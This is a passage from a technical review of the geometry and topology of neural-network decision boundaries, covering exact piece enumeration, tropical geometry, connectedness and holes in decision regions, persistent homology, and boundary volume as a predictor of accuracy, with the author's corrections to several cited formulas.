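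Humayun and colleagues don't compare their method with the usual one, which colours a grid of sampled points by label. But their counts show how coarse a grid can be. One slice through three cat pictures contained 119,895 cells, and a grid of 100 × 100 points can land in at most 10,000 of them. Most of the missed cells probably contain no boundary, but some may contain a thin strip of another label. For example,

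F(x) = ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 0.01) + ReLU(x − 0.02) − 0.005

is positive only between 0.005 and 0.015. A grid with a point at every multiple of 0.1 misses the strip completely, while the exact method finds both of its edges. A grid also can't locate folds, or show whether two nearby patches of one label touch.

Knowing the exact boundary makes it easy to generate inputs that lie on it. In a network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, inputs on the boundary between "top" and "trouser" looked like a mixture of the two. In a network trained on digits, some inputs on the boundary between 2 and 3 looked clearly like a 3, so the boundary there was in the wrong place.

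However, most of the paper's measurements are of the linear pieces rather than the boundary. On the same slice, a convolutional network trained on MNIST had 8,814 pieces, while a fully connected one with slightly more parameters had 318. A convolutional layer applies each filter at every position in the image, so the same weights cut the plane many times. In another test, which compared two networks of the same design, the one that learned the harder outline had more pieces. *Expressivity Saturation* (2026), which also enumerates pieces exactly in two dimensions, instead reports that networks use fewer pieces as tasks get more complex.

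The results of Humayun and colleagues give little support for their view that a high density of pieces around test images is a sign of better generalisation. Training on randomly altered copies of the images made the pieces around 90 test images much denser in VGG-11, but changed their density less in VGG-16. VGG-16 had denser pieces overall, yet both networks reached about 51% accuracy when trained this way.

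They also suggest that one slice per image may be enough, because the average size of a piece varied 13 to 30 times less between slices than individual pieces varied within a slice. But an average over many pieces always varies much less than the pieces themselves, and the comparison doesn't show whether different slices have similar boundaries.

In *AffineLens*, Wei, Qi and colleagues (2026) find pieces in more than two dimensions. Their program starts in one piece, uses linear programming to find which sides lead to a neighbour, and continues until it finds no new pieces. For a single layer of 64 neurons, it found 742 pieces with two inputs, 15,800 with three, 188,312 with four and 2,149,855 with five, the most they tried. With the 3,072 inputs of CIFAR-10, a layer of 100 neurons can have 2¹⁰⁰ pieces, or about 10³⁰. For image networks, they therefore vary only two randomly chosen input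 values. They warn that sampling can systematically miss small pieces near the decision boundary, but they don't measure how often this happens.

### Power diagrams and the angle of a fold

Even an exact slice can distort how sharply the boundary bends, because the true angle of a fold depends on the full slopes of the two pieces that meet there. Balestriero, Cosentino and colleagues (2019) give a formula for this angle in *The Geometry of Deep Networks*, as part of a general account of how layers divide up space.

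In their account, the pieces of a layer form a power diagram. Such a diagram has a set of centres, and each centre μ has a number ρ attached to it. A point x belongs to the centre with the smallest value of

|x − μ|² − ρ.

If every ρ is the same, each point belongs to its nearest centre, and raising one ρ enlarges that centre's cell. Since |x|² is the same for every centre, the centre with the smallest |x − μ|² − ρ is also the one with the largest μ·x + (ρ − |μ|²)/2. The diagram therefore divides space according to which of several linear functions is largest. A ReLU neuron also divides space this way, since its output is the larger of zero and w·x + b.

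A layer has one centre for every possible set of active neurons, which is the sum of those neurons' weight vectors. In the worked example, the centres are (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the values of ρ are 0, 1, 1 and 2, and the cells are the four quadrants. The next layer divides each cell with another power diagram, which stops at the cell's sides. Because each neuron's weights contribute to many centres, training generally can't reshape one cell without changing others. In the networks that Balestriero and colleagues trained, no linear piece contained more than one image, unless they made the network drastically smaller and looked only at the first layers.

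If the slopes on the two sides of a fold are a and a′, the angle of the fold is given by

cos θ = |a·a′| / (|a| |a′|).

At (1, 0) the slopes are (1, 0) and (1, 1), so cos θ = 1/√2 and the angle is 45°. The vertical bars around a·a′ cause an error at sharp folds. For example, F = x + ReLU(y − 2x) has slopes (1, 0) and (−1, 1). Its boundary comes up the y-axis to the origin and then turns back down the diagonal y = x, a turn of 135°, but the printed formula gives 45°. Without the bars, the formula gives the correct angle in both cases.

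The offsets don't appear in the formula, so they don't affect the angle between two given facets. Changing −1 to −2 in the worked example moves the corners to (2, 0) and (0, 2), but both turns stay at 45°. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that a network's biases are irrelevant to the boundary's curvature, which is true of these angles, but the biases also determine which pieces the boundary passes through. With +1 in place of −1, F is positive everywhere and there is no boundary.

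Balestriero and colleagues also state where the boundary bends most: in parts of the input space where few ReLU neurons are active. They derive this for a network with one hidden layer whose weight vectors are perpendicular to each other. The formula they print for this case gives 60° at the corner (1, 0), because it leaves out some squares and a square root. In the corrected version, if a neuron switches on while k others of equal strength are active,

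tan θ = 1/√k.

The fold is 45° for k = 1, about 27° for k = 4 and about 6° for k = 100. The proposition still holds after the correction, because a new neuron changes the direction of a long slope vector less than that of a short one.

It is much less certain that this carries over to image networks. A typical first layer with 64 filters has 65,536 neurons on a CIFAR-10 image, but at most 3,072 weight vectors can be perpendicular to each other in the 3,072-dimensional input space. When weights aren't perpendicular, the contributions of active neurons can cancel. Suppose five active neurons each add (1, 0) to the slope and five others each add (−0.8, 0). The total is (1, 0), so another neuron that adds (0, 1) bends the boundary by 45°. If all eleven contributions kept their lengths but were perpendicular to each other, the fold would be about 19°. The proposition also concerns only the angle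 of each fold, not the number of folds, and many small folds can bend a boundary as much as a few large ones.

### The boundary as a tie between two maxima

Tropical geometry describes the same boundaries using an algebra in which the "sum" of two numbers is the larger one and their "product" is their ordinary sum. A polynomial in this algebra is the maximum of several linear functions. *Tropical Geometry of Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang, Naitzat and Lim, 2018) proves that every ReLU network with whole-number weights computes a difference U − V of two such maxima. The restriction to whole numbers matters little in practice, because fractions can approximate any weights and rescaling turns the fractions into whole numbers.

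In the worked example,

U = max(0, x, y, x + y) and V = 1.

The boundary is where U and V are equal. Zhang and colleagues show that it lies within the folds of max(U, V), but may not include all of them. Here max(U, V) is max(1, x, y, x + y), which has folds along the three boundary segments and along two extra rays from the corners, one running right and one running up. On these rays, two terms of U tie and F doesn't change sign. Brandenburg, Loho and Montúfar (2024), in *The Real Tropical Geometry of Neural Networks*, separate the boundary from the extra folds by tracking which terms belong to U and which to V. *From Universal Approximation Theorem to Tropical Geometry of Multi-Layer Perceptrons* (2025) instead places the boundary within the folds of U and V taken separately. The example contradicts this, since U has folds only along the axes, V has none, and most of the boundary is on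 neither axis.

This description also gives a way to count the boundary's facets. Each linear function becomes a point, with its slope as the horizontal position and its offset as the height. Each edge on the upper surface of the points' convex hull corresponds to a fold of the larger of U and V, and the edges that join a point of V to a point of U correspond to the facets of the boundary. In the example, V's point is at (0, 0) with height 1, and three edges join it to (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), so the boundary has three facets.

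Piwek, Klukowski and Hu (2023), in *Exact Count of Boundary Pieces of ReLU Classifiers*, use this correspondence to count facets exactly, without requiring whole-number weights. They trained classifiers on 300 points from each of two classes in a square. After ordinary training, the boundary had 491 facets and the test accuracy was 99.65%. After adversarial training, it had 254 facets and the accuracy was 100%. During training, the number of facets changed largely independently of the total number of linear pieces, so the piece counts from SplineCam and AffineLens are poor substitutes for measuring the boundary.

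A facet count also doesn't measure how much a boundary bends. Rounding off a right-angled corner with ten short facets raises the count, but the boundary still turns by 90° in total. Piwek and colleagues acknowledge that their count leaves out the length of the facets and how they fit together.

The arrangement of the pieces may still be related to the decision boundary. In *Topological Signatures of ReLU Neural Network Activation Patterns*, Bosca, Tanweer and colleagues (2025) link every piece to its neighbours to form a graph, then split the graph in two where its connections are weakest. In two-label problems, the split appears to correlate with the decision boundary, although it uses no labels. Humayun and colleagues similarly found that, in a network that had learned the surface of a three-dimensional rabbit, many neurons in the deeper layers switched close to that surface.

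*Geometric Capacity of Transformers* (2026) extends the tropical description to transformers, and *Sparsity is Combinatorial Depth* (2026) extends it to networks that send each input through only some of their parts. Standard transformers aren't piecewise linear, so the description can be exact only for simplified versions of them.

Zhang and colleagues also bound the number of separate regions. The set where F is positive has at most as many connected parts as U has linear pieces, and the set where F is negative has at most as many as V has. In the example, V has one piece, so the negative region must be connected. It also extends to infinity, which Brandenburg and colleagues note is true of every decision region when no layer is wider than the input. In an image network, U and V can have so many pieces that the bound is useless, and testing whether a region is connected requires searching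 for paths through it.

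## Whether each class occupies one connected region without holes

The inputs that a network labels "puma" could form one connected region or thousands of separate ones. Fawzi and colleagues tested for separate regions by trying to connect pairs of inputs that had the same label with a path that stayed inside that label's region. They found such a path in all 3,000 attempts on CaffeNet, an ImageNet network.

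### Paths between inputs with the same label

Their algorithm starts from the straight line between the two inputs and checks the label at its midpoint. If the label is wrong, the algorithm moves the midpoint just far enough to restore the right one. This gives a path of two straight segments, and the algorithm checks the labels at sampled points along both. If any label is wrong, it repeats the procedure on each segment. The finished path is a chain of straight segments that bends where the direct line would have left the region.

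Fawzi and colleagues tried three kinds of pair, with 1,000 pairs of each:

- two validation images with the same predicted label
- a validation image and an image from another class, altered slightly so that the network gave it the first image's label
- a validation image and random noise, altered in the same way.

The paths they found were nearly straight.

The altered images test the idea that adversarial examples lie in isolated pockets. If a photograph of a bus that the network labels "puma" lay in its own pocket, no path through images labeled "puma" would connect it to the photographs of pumas. The paths suggest instead that the main "puma" region extends very close to pictures of other things, and to noise.

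The pairs of unaltered images also limit how many images can lie on islands. With no failures in 1,000 attempts, the failure rate for such pairs is very probably below 0.3%. If each region had one main piece and a few small islands, two random images would lie on different pieces about twice as often as a single image lies on an island. Islands would therefore contain at most about 0.15% of the images. There could still be islands far from any image, since the experiment could not have found them.

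It also depends on every path staying entirely in the region. The algorithm checks only sampled points along each path, so it could miss a gap narrower than the spacing between them. Fawzi and colleagues don't report testing the algorithm on a region they knew to be in several pieces.

The regions are connected but not convex. When Fawzi and colleagues mixed two images from the same region in random proportions, the mixture kept the label about 80% of the time. Mixtures of five or more images usually lost the label. This may be partly because averaging five unrelated photographs removes more than half of the contrast and leaves a grey blur.

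### Filling a loop

A path-connected region can still have a hole like a doughnut's. Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, looked for such holes by trying to fill loops. A loop can shrink to a point inside a region exactly when a disc-shaped surface within the region can fill it, because the loop sweeps out such a surface as it shrinks.

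To make a loop, they took four images with the same predicted label and joined each to the next with the path algorithm of Fawzi and colleagues. They then stretched a first surface between the four images:

Q(u, v) = (1 − u)(1 − v)x₀₀ + u(1 − v)x₁₀ + (1 − u)v x₀₁ + uv x₁₁,

where u and v run from 0 to 1. Every point on this surface is a weighted average of the four images, and its centre is their plain average.

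The program checks the labels on a grid of points across the surface and accepts the surface if they are all correct. Otherwise, it cuts the surface into four patches, which creates new corner points. If a new corner inside the loop has the wrong label, a search like DeepFool moves it into the region, and bisection then brings it back to just inside the boundary. The loop itself stays fixed. The program checks each patch in the same way and keeps subdividing those that fail.

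The program also accepts a patch without checking its interior if its four corners have the right label and lie close enough together. The default limit is the distance an image moves when every pixel value changes by half a step on the 0 to 255 scale. Subdivision stops after 14 rounds. If any patch still meets neither condition, Swaminathan and Akgün count the loop as unresolved.

They tested six ImageNet networks, with one loop for each of the 1,000 labels, and the program filled all 6,000 loops. No loop needed more than ten rounds. The effort varied a great deal between networks:

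| Network | Loops filled without subdivision | Average number of patches |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 6.5% | 24,248 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 8.4% | 21,188 |
| ResNet-50 | 15.9% | 15,644 |
| ViT-B/16 | 27.9% | 6,799 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 38.6% | 5,198 |
| Swin-T | 41.5% | 4,462 |

The three newer designs, at the bottom of the table, needed the fewest patches. Swaminathan and Akgün don't explain why, and each network had its own set of images, so the comparison isn't controlled. Visiting the same four images in a different order around the loop also changed whether the surface needed subdividing for about one label in five.

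They then compared trained and untrained networks on CIFAR-100, which has small photographs like CIFAR-10's but in 100 classes. An untrained network gives almost every image the same label, so they adjusted the untrained networks by subtracting from each logit its average over the test images. The program filled all 2,000 loops in two trained networks but only 877 of 1,520 in two untrained ones. On average, 82% of the sampled points on the first surface had the right label in the trained networks, against 7% in the untrained ones.

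An unresolved loop doesn't prove there is a hole, since the program may have failed to find a surface that exists. The adjustment also changes the untrained networks' regions, so training may not account for the whole difference. But the comparison shows that the program can fail on a neural network with 3,072 inputs.

### How much the fillings prove

Swaminathan and Akgün also ran the program on an artificial region with a known hole. The label depended on only two of 3,072 coordinates, and the region was a flat ring in those two. The program left a loop around the hole unresolved when the hole's radius was at least half a grey level, the program's own limit for small patches. When the radius was a quarter of a grey level or less, the program missed the hole and accepted the loop. It immediately accepted a loop that didn't go around the hole.

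Half a grey level is large compared with the distances at which labels change, so an unchecked patch is big enough to contain other labels. On a CIFAR image, it is a Euclidean distance of about 0.11, which is roughly the median distance from a test image to the nearest boundary in the ordinary CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 that Paiton and colleagues attacked. On ImageNet, DeepFool fooled GoogLeNet with changes of only about a quarter of a grey level for a picture of medium brightness.

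Such patches seem to make up most of the harder fillings. Swaminathan and Akgün filled 112 loops using limits of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 grey levels. Each halving multiplied the average number of patches by about 3.3, from 820 at 1 grey level to 29,514 at 0.125. Halving the limit would add few patches if most passed the label check, and would quadruple the number if the program had to split every patch again. The program therefore probably accepted most patches for their size alone.

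Swaminathan and Akgün examined two fillings more closely, checking 4,225 points on each. They found no wrong labels on one and only six on the other, all inside small unchecked patches. However, the filling with the six wrong labels had 14,161 patches, so most patches contained no checked point. The repair step succeeded on every loop at the default limit, but failed on 13 of 588 loops at the other three limits.

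The 6,000 acceptances alone can't rule out that a region consists of many tiny, separate pieces with gaps narrower than half a grey level. The repair step could move each corner onto one of these pieces, and the program would accept the small patches between them. The closer look found few wrong labels, which makes this unlikely for those two fillings.

The loops are also easy to fill because their sides are nearly straight, which keeps them close to the four-sided figure with the images at its corners. A region could have a hole that only a loop with long detours would go around, and the main test used only one loop per ImageNet region. Swaminathan and Akgün also filled 800 more loops made by reordering the images, though, and another 135 that included images chosen to be far apart.

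The surfaces also don't consist of images that resemble photographs. The average of four unrelated pictures has about half their contrast, and the repair step may move pixel values outside the range that an image file can store. The result therefore applies to the region in the whole input space. Among realistic photographs alone, the pumas could still form several separate groups.

### What a hole would take

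A rubber band around a ball can always slide off, so if a ball is removed from three-dimensional space, every loop in the remaining space can still shrink to a point. A band around an infinitely long pole can't slide off, and a band threaded through a closed ring is also stuck. An obstacle in three dimensions can stop a loop from shrinking only if it contains a curve that either closes up or never ends.

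In D dimensions, the obstacle has to contain something with D − 2 dimensions that closes up or goes on forever. Splitting a region into pieces takes a wall with D − 1 dimensions, again without an edge that a path could go around:

| Input space | Dimensions of a wall that splits a region | Dimensions needed to block a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Plane | 1 | 0 |
| Ordinary space | 2 | 1 |
| CIFAR images | 3,071 | 3,070 |
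| ImageNet images, 224 pixels wide | 150,527 | 150,526 |

In the plane, a compact blob of "cat" inside the "dog" region can prevent a loop around it from being filled in without leaving the "dog" region. To do this in higher dimensions, the "cat" region would have to stretch across the space in all but two directions, and the loop could slip through any gap. On this view, one should expect loops in high dimensions to be fillable even if the region surrounds many patches of other labels.

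Swaminathan and Akgün reply that high dimension alone doesn't rule out holes, and their artificial ring is an example. Its hole exists because the label doesn't depend on 3,070 of the coordinates, so the obstacle extends along all of them. Real networks are partly like this, since their logits barely change along the flat directions that Jetley and colleagues identified. If a label depended on only m directions, an obstacle with m − 2 dimensions among those would be enough to create a hole. But a slight response to the other directions is enough to open a gap somewhere in the obstacle. Swaminathan and Akgün note that a network trained on full images to imitate the ring might bridge the hole outside the ring's plane.

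The program left some loops unresolved in untrained networks, so its success isn't automatic at this dimension. It may succeed on trained networks for a simpler reason: points with any given label lie very close to almost any input. In three fillings that Swaminathan and Akgün examined, wherever a corner of the surface had left the region, the repair step reached the right label by moving the corner no more than about a twentieth of a grey level. The path algorithm also repairs points by moving them slightly, so it benefits in the same way.

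If this is right, the regions are easy to join up and fill because attacks can easily change an image's label. Adversarially trained networks would then be a harder test, since their boundaries lie much farther from the images, but neither study includes one.

### When a narrow network has no choice

For some networks, connected regions are a mathematical necessity. Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein (2018), in *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions*, prove that every decision region is connected if a network meets these conditions:

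- no hidden layer is wider than the layer before it, starting from the input
- every hidden layer's weight matrix has full rank, which random or trained weights almost always have
- the activation function is continuous, always increasing, and takes every value from −∞ to ∞.

Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small positive number instead of setting them to zero, is an activation function of this kind.

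The proof works backwards from the output. In the space of last-layer features, label i scores higher than each other label on one side of a hyperplane. Its region there is the intersection of these half-spaces, which is convex and therefore connected. Inverting the activation function can bend this region but keeps it connected. Inverting the weights replaces each point with a flat set of inputs, and these sets are parallel to each other, so the region again stays connected. Repeating these two steps back to the first layer shows that the region is connected in input space.

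The argument fails if a layer is wider than the one before it. The features then fill only a thin slice of the wider layer's space, and a slice through a connected region can be in several pieces. Nguyen and colleagues give an example with two inputs, a layer of one neuron and then a layer of two. The single neuron reduces the input to x + y, and the next layer bends this line into a V. A straight cut across the V separates both tips from the middle. One label therefore covers the two half-planes x + y > 2 and x + y < −4, and the other covers the strip between them.

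ReLU doesn't meet the third condition, because it turns every negative number into zero. Nguyen and colleagues show a ReLU network with two neurons in every layer and a decision region in two pieces. Beise, Dias Da Cruz and Schröder (2018), in *On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks*, prove a weaker result. If no layer is wider than the input, every piece of every decision region extends to infinity, so a region may have several pieces but none can be enclosed on all sides. Brandenburg and colleagues also note this result for ReLU networks.

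This is because enclosing a bounded region in d dimensions takes at least d + 1 flat sides, and a layer with d neurons provides only d. In the plane, for example, it takes at least three straight lines. ReLU also lets regions extend to infinity in another way. Once a first-layer neuron is off, its input can become ever more negative without changing anything in later layers.

One extra neuron is enough to close off an island. With two inputs and three ReLU neurons,

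F(x, y) = 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(y) − ReLU(−x − y)

is positive only inside a hexagon around the origin. This network also has a region with a hole, since a loop around the hexagon can't shrink without crossing it. If the network had a third input and ignored it, the hexagon would become an endless column, and the loop would still be stuck.

Beise and colleagues tested their theorem on points from two nested spheres, where the decision boundary had to enclose the inner sphere. They used 2, 3, 8 or 20 inputs, with hidden layers as wide as the input or one neuron wider, and trained each design 100 times. Only the wider networks ever classified every test point correctly, and some wider designs with 8 and 20 inputs never did.

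The limit matters much less for images. On MNIST and two similar data sets, Beise and colleagues fitted every training image with networks far narrower than the 784 inputs. Separating these images evidently doesn't require enclosing a class on all sides.

Neither theorem explains the connected regions in CaffeNet, whose first layer has about 290,000 ReLU neurons for about 155,000 input values. A network this wide can represent disconnected regions, and some networks trained on wrong labels do have them. The paths that Fawzi and colleagues found therefore result from what the network learned or from the high dimension, not from a limit on what it could represent.

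Nguyen and colleagues see forced connections as a danger. They trained a network with 784 hidden neurons on rotated copies of a single digit 1. The first class contained rotations of up to 5° in either direction, and the second contained rotations of 15° to 20° in either direction. The theorem requires the second class to have a connected region, even though its images form two separate groups. Nguyen and colleagues found a path of two straight segments between the groups, passing through an adversarial example, an almost upright digit with a small change. The network assigned all 10,000 points they sampled on each segment to the second class.

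They conclude that a network needs a layer wider than its input to avoid such paths. Extra width makes separate regions possible but doesn't guarantee them. CaffeNet is wide enough, but Fawzi and colleagues found paths from real images to altered images of other classes in all 1,000 attempts.

### What persistent homology measures

Path and loop searches test one pair of points or one loop at a time. Persistent homology estimates all the pieces and holes of a shape at once from a sample of its points. It describes the shape by its Betti numbers. β₀ is the number of separate pieces, β₁ the number of independent loops that no surface in the shape fills, and β₂ the number of enclosed cavities. The surface of a doughnut has β₀ = 1, β₁ = 2 and β₂ = 1, as Carrière, Ike and colleagues (2026) explain in *Persistence-based topological optimization*.

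To estimate these numbers, a program links all points within some distance of each other and fills in the triangles and higher-dimensional blocks that the links form. It then gradually increases the distance. At first every point is a separate piece, then loops appear, and eventually everything merges into one piece. Features that last over a wide range of distances probably belong to the shape, while short-lived ones are probably accidents of the sample.

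In *Topological Data Analysis of Decision Boundaries with Application to Model Selection* (2018), Ramamurthy, Varshney and Mody adapted this method to decision boundaries. Their version first links nearby points with different labels, since the boundary must pass between them. It then links points with the same label that share a neighbour on the other side of the boundary. On an artificial two-dimensional data set whose boundary consisted of 25 circles of various sizes, it found all 25.

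They also prove that the method works when, roughly, each class has sample points close to every part of the boundary and, for one class, the spacing is less than about a sixth of the radius of the smallest ball in the definition of global curvature. Sampling this densely is feasible for a curve in the plane, but for a 3,071-dimensional surface, halving the spacing multiplies the number of points needed by about 2³⁰⁷¹, or 10⁹²⁴.

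Ramamurthy and colleagues trained a separate network for each of the 45 pairs of classes in MNIST, in Fashion-MNIST and in CIFAR-10. For each network, they computed β₀ and β₁ from about 2,000 test images and the labels the network gave them, then added up these counts over all distances to get one complexity score.

The network affects such a score only through the labels it gives the test images, so two networks that agree on those images get the same score, however different their boundaries are elsewhere. The MNIST networks were over 99% accurate on average, so their labels were nearly the same as the true ones. For each of the 45 pairs of digits, the published loop score is the same whether it is computed from the networks' labels or the true labels. The method therefore measured how the images of two classes are arranged, and almost nothing about the networks.

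The scores may still help in choosing a network for new data, which was the paper's purpose. The task of telling 0 from 4 has a score of 479. The network trained on 0 and 9, with a score of 525, classified 96.08% of this task's examples correctly, while the one trained on 0 and 5, with a score of 1,058, classified only 63.41% correctly. But topology may not be the reason, since a handwritten 9 also looks more like a 4 than a 5 does. Over all pairs, networks with scores close to that of the new data did better on average than those with very different scores. The exception was among networks that scored lower than the new data, where a closer score made no difference or gave slightly worse results.

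*Finding the Homology of Decision Boundaries with Active Learning* (Li, Dasarathy and colleagues, 2020) reduces the number of labels needed by choosing which points to label, but it's still hard to cover a surface with thousands of dimensions. Computing time is also a limit, and most studies stop at β₁. Even an exact result of β₁ = 0 wouldn't prove that a region is simply connected, because homology also counts a loop as filled if it is the edge of a surface with handles, and such a loop may not shrink to a point within the region.

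Persistent homology can also be used during training. *A Topological Regularizer for Classifiers via Persistent Homology* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2018) adds a penalty for unnecessary pieces and holes in the boundary. As Carrière and colleagues describe it, the method links each data point to its nearest neighbours and tracks the network's output across these links. The penalty for each unnecessary piece or hole is based on how much the output would have to change to remove it, which is little for a small island around one mislabelled point. Here too, the method can simplify the boundary only to the extent that the data points reveal its shape.

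Some newer work studies the topology of a network's features or outputs instead of its decision regions. In *Topology of Out-of-Distribution Examples in Deep Neural Networks*, Datta, Hennig and colleagues (2025) apply persistent homology to the 512 features that a ResNet-18 computes just before its logits, using samples of up to 150 images. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, the connected components merged at shorter distances for CIFAR-10 images than for CIFAR-100 images, which were not in its training data. This shows that the network places images like its training data close together in feature space. In *Constructive Bounds for the Topological Expressivity of Neural Networks*, Beshkov (2026) proves that ReLU networks of certain widths can produce a connected set of outputs with any chosen numbers of holes. This result does not limit the number of holes in a decision region.

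## Whether the size of the boundary predicts accuracy on new data

A decision region can be in one piece and have no holes but still have a crumpled boundary, which has more area than a flat one would in the same space. A network that memorises unusual training images has to bend its boundary around them, so one might expect networks with larger boundaries to be less accurate on new data. Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026) tested this idea on image classifiers in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*.

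### From area to a thin shell

Burfitt and colleagues measure the volume of a thin shell around the decision boundary, because adding up the area of this 3,071-dimensional surface piece by piece isn't feasible. The shell contains every point within a distance ε of the surface on either side, so its volume is about 2ε times the area.

The unit sphere in ordinary space has an area of 4π. With ε = 0.1, its shell lies between the radii 0.9 and 1.1 and has a volume of

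(4π/3)(1.1³ − 0.9³) ≈ 2.522,

while 2ε times the area is 2.513. The small gap comes from curvature, because the outer half of the shell gains slightly more volume than the inner half loses. Hermann Weyl worked out the general formula in 1939. For a smooth surface with one dimension fewer than the space around it,

V(ε) = 2ε(k₀ + ε²k₂/3 + ε⁴k₄/15 + …),

where k₀ is the area and the other terms depend on curvature. The formula holds as long as the shell doesn't run into itself.

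How small ε has to be depends on the dimension. For a unit sphere in 3,072 dimensions, a shell with ε = 0.001 has about 3.5 times the estimated volume, because all 3,071 curved directions add to the error. Trained boundaries are flat in most directions near data, which should keep the error much smaller. ReLU boundaries also have folds, where Weyl's formula doesn't apply directly. Burfitt and colleagues treat these boundaries as approximations to smooth surfaces.

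### Counting points near the boundary

To estimate the shell's volume, they scatter random points and check whether the label changes within ε of each one. The fraction of points where it does is their estimate of the fraction of the sampled space that the shell fills. The sampling error depends on the number of points but not on the dimension. With the 100,000 points they used, its standard deviation is at most 0.16 percentage points.

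They search for a label change with the one-step fast gradient sign method, which raises or lowers every pixel value by ε according to the sign of the gradient. Distance therefore means the largest change to any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. They use values of ε from 0.0003 to 0.003, all less than one grey level.

They sampled points in two places:

- TrainBvol uses points near training images. Each point is a training image with random noise of up to ±δ on every pixel.
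- LAdvBvol uses points near the boundary between classes. Ten rounds of bisection between two training images with different labels find a point close to the boundary, and the program adds the same kind of noise to that point.

They set δ to 0.2, except for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, where they needed 0.05 to get clean results. They left out the results from a third measure, which covered the whole range of possible images, because those results were too noisy.

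### Boundary volume and accuracy under dropout

Burfitt and colleagues trained small networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 with different amounts of dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons at each training step to discourage memorising. They applied dropout to the last hidden layer at rates from 0 to 0.5 and trained ten networks at each rate.

| Network | Dropout rate with best test accuracy | TrainBvol as dropout rises | LAdvBvol as dropout rises |
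|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, MNIST, SGD | Highest rates | Falls | Rises |
| Convolutional, MNIST, Adam | About 0.4 | Lowest at 0.3 | Generally rises |
| Convolutional, Fashion-MNIST, Adam | 0.3 to 0.4 | Lowest at about 0.3 | Rises slightly |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10, Adam | 0.3 to 0.5 | Lowest at 0.2 to 0.3 | Rises slightly, with much noise |
| Fully connected, MNIST, SGD | About 0.1 | Lowest at 0.1 to 0.15 | Falls |
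| Fully connected, MNIST, Adam | About 0.1 | Lowest at 0.1 to 0.15 | Rises |
| Fully connected, Fashion-MNIST, Adam | Where LAdvBvol peaks | Falls | Rises, then falls |
| Fully connected, CIFAR-10, Adam | Peaks at 0.1, 0.25 and 0.35 | Rises and falls repeatedly | Lowest at the same three rates |

In the convolutional networks, TrainBvol is lowest at or just before the dropout rate with the best accuracy. This is the clearest support for the idea that networks with smaller boundaries generalise better.

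However, the abstract describes boundary volume as inversely proportional to accuracy in these networks. This can't be literally true, because volume would then fall by only about 1% when accuracy rose from 98% to 99%. The looser claim that volume falls as accuracy rises is also false for LAdvBvol, which generally increases with dropout while accuracy is still improving.

For fully connected networks, Burfitt and colleagues claim only that the best accuracy coincides with a turning point in one of the two measures. Such a match could easily occur by chance, because there are two measures and both highs and lows count as turning points. The three matching peaks on CIFAR-10 are particularly doubtful because the results there are noisy.

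### What else changes the count

A one-step search can miss label changes, so it tends to underestimate the shell's volume. Its steps are about a tenth as large as those in the attacks Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used, so it probably misses fewer changes than their one-step attack did. But the share it misses may differ between networks. Burfitt and colleagues observed that after long training, gradients far from the boundary became so small that the computer often rounded them to zero, which leaves the search with no direction to follow.

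They also trained for longer at higher dropout rates in all four convolutional series. On MNIST with SGD, for example, they trained for 200 passes through the data without dropout and 450 at a rate of 0.5. Part of the fall in TrainBvol could therefore come from the search failing more often. This wouldn't explain why TrainBvol rises again at the highest rates in the other three series.

Another problem is the definition of distance. Weyl's formula uses Euclidean distance, but the search limits the largest change to any pixel. To connect the two, Burfitt and colleagues prove a theorem about the ratio of these distances from a point to a random flat boundary. In n dimensions, they give the average ratio as

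√(n/π) Γ(n/2) / Γ((n+1)/2),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial. This approaches √(2/π), or about 0.80, as n grows. But a Euclidean distance can never be smaller than the corresponding largest-coordinate distance, because the length of a change is at least as great as its largest coordinate. The ratio therefore can't be below 1.

The mistake is in the proof, which places the point at (1, …, 1)/√n but treats its largest coordinate as 1 instead of 1/√n. Multiplying the result by √n corrects it. The same answer follows from the distance formulas for a flat boundary with normal w. The Euclidean distance is |F| / |w| and the largest-coordinate distance is |F| / Σ|wᵢ|, so their ratio is

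Σ|wᵢ| / |w|.

For a random normal in 3,072 dimensions, this averages about 44. The ratio's standard deviation is still at most about 2.4% of its average.

The missing factor is the same for every network with the same number of inputs, so it doesn't affect comparisons between them. But leaving it out makes the shells look much thinner than they are. On CIFAR-10, an ε of 0.0025 corresponds to a Euclidean distance of about 0.11 if the normal is spread over the pixels like a random direction. That is about the distance from a typical test image to the boundary in the ordinary ResNet-50 of Paiton and colleagues.

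A more serious problem is that a trained network's normals aren't random. The ratio is 1 if the boundary depends on a single pixel value, about 14 if the normal is spread randomly over 300 pixel values, and about 55 if the boundary depends equally on all 3,072. If dropout leads a network to use more of the image, the same ε covers a greater Euclidean distance and LAdvBvol rises, even if the boundary's area stays the same. Burfitt and colleagues cite the flatness that Fawzi and colleagues found, but flatness doesn't solve this problem because a flat boundary can have a normal in any direction.

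TrainBvol also depends heavily on how close the boundary is to the training images. Suppose the boundary near an image is flat, at Euclidean distance r, and its normal is spread over many pixels. The noise moves the image along the normal by a random amount with a standard deviation of δ/√3. The share of samples that land in a thin shell is then proportional to

exp(−3r² / (2δ²)).

With δ = 0.2, moving the sheet from a distance of 0.1 to 0.4 reduces this share about 280-fold. The boundary then has less area inside the sampled cube, but it is just as flat. A smaller TrainBvol can therefore mean either that the boundary is simpler or that it is further away. For the convolutional CIFAR-10 networks, δ is 0.05, so the noise moves an image only about 0.03 along the normal. If the shell reaches 0.11 to each side, TrainBvol is essentially the share of training images that lie within 0.11 of the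 boundary.

This would also explain why TrainBvol grows faster than in proportion to ε on MNIST. Burfitt and colleagues attribute this growth to curvature, but a flat boundary could have the same effect, because a thicker shell reaches closer to the images, where the samples are denser.

### Thickness and complexity

Yang, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models*, measure how gradually a network changes its mind between two labels. They take a training image with predicted label i and an adversarial example that an attack has pushed towards another label j. Along the line between them, they track the difference between the two labels' probabilities,

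g = p_i − p_j.

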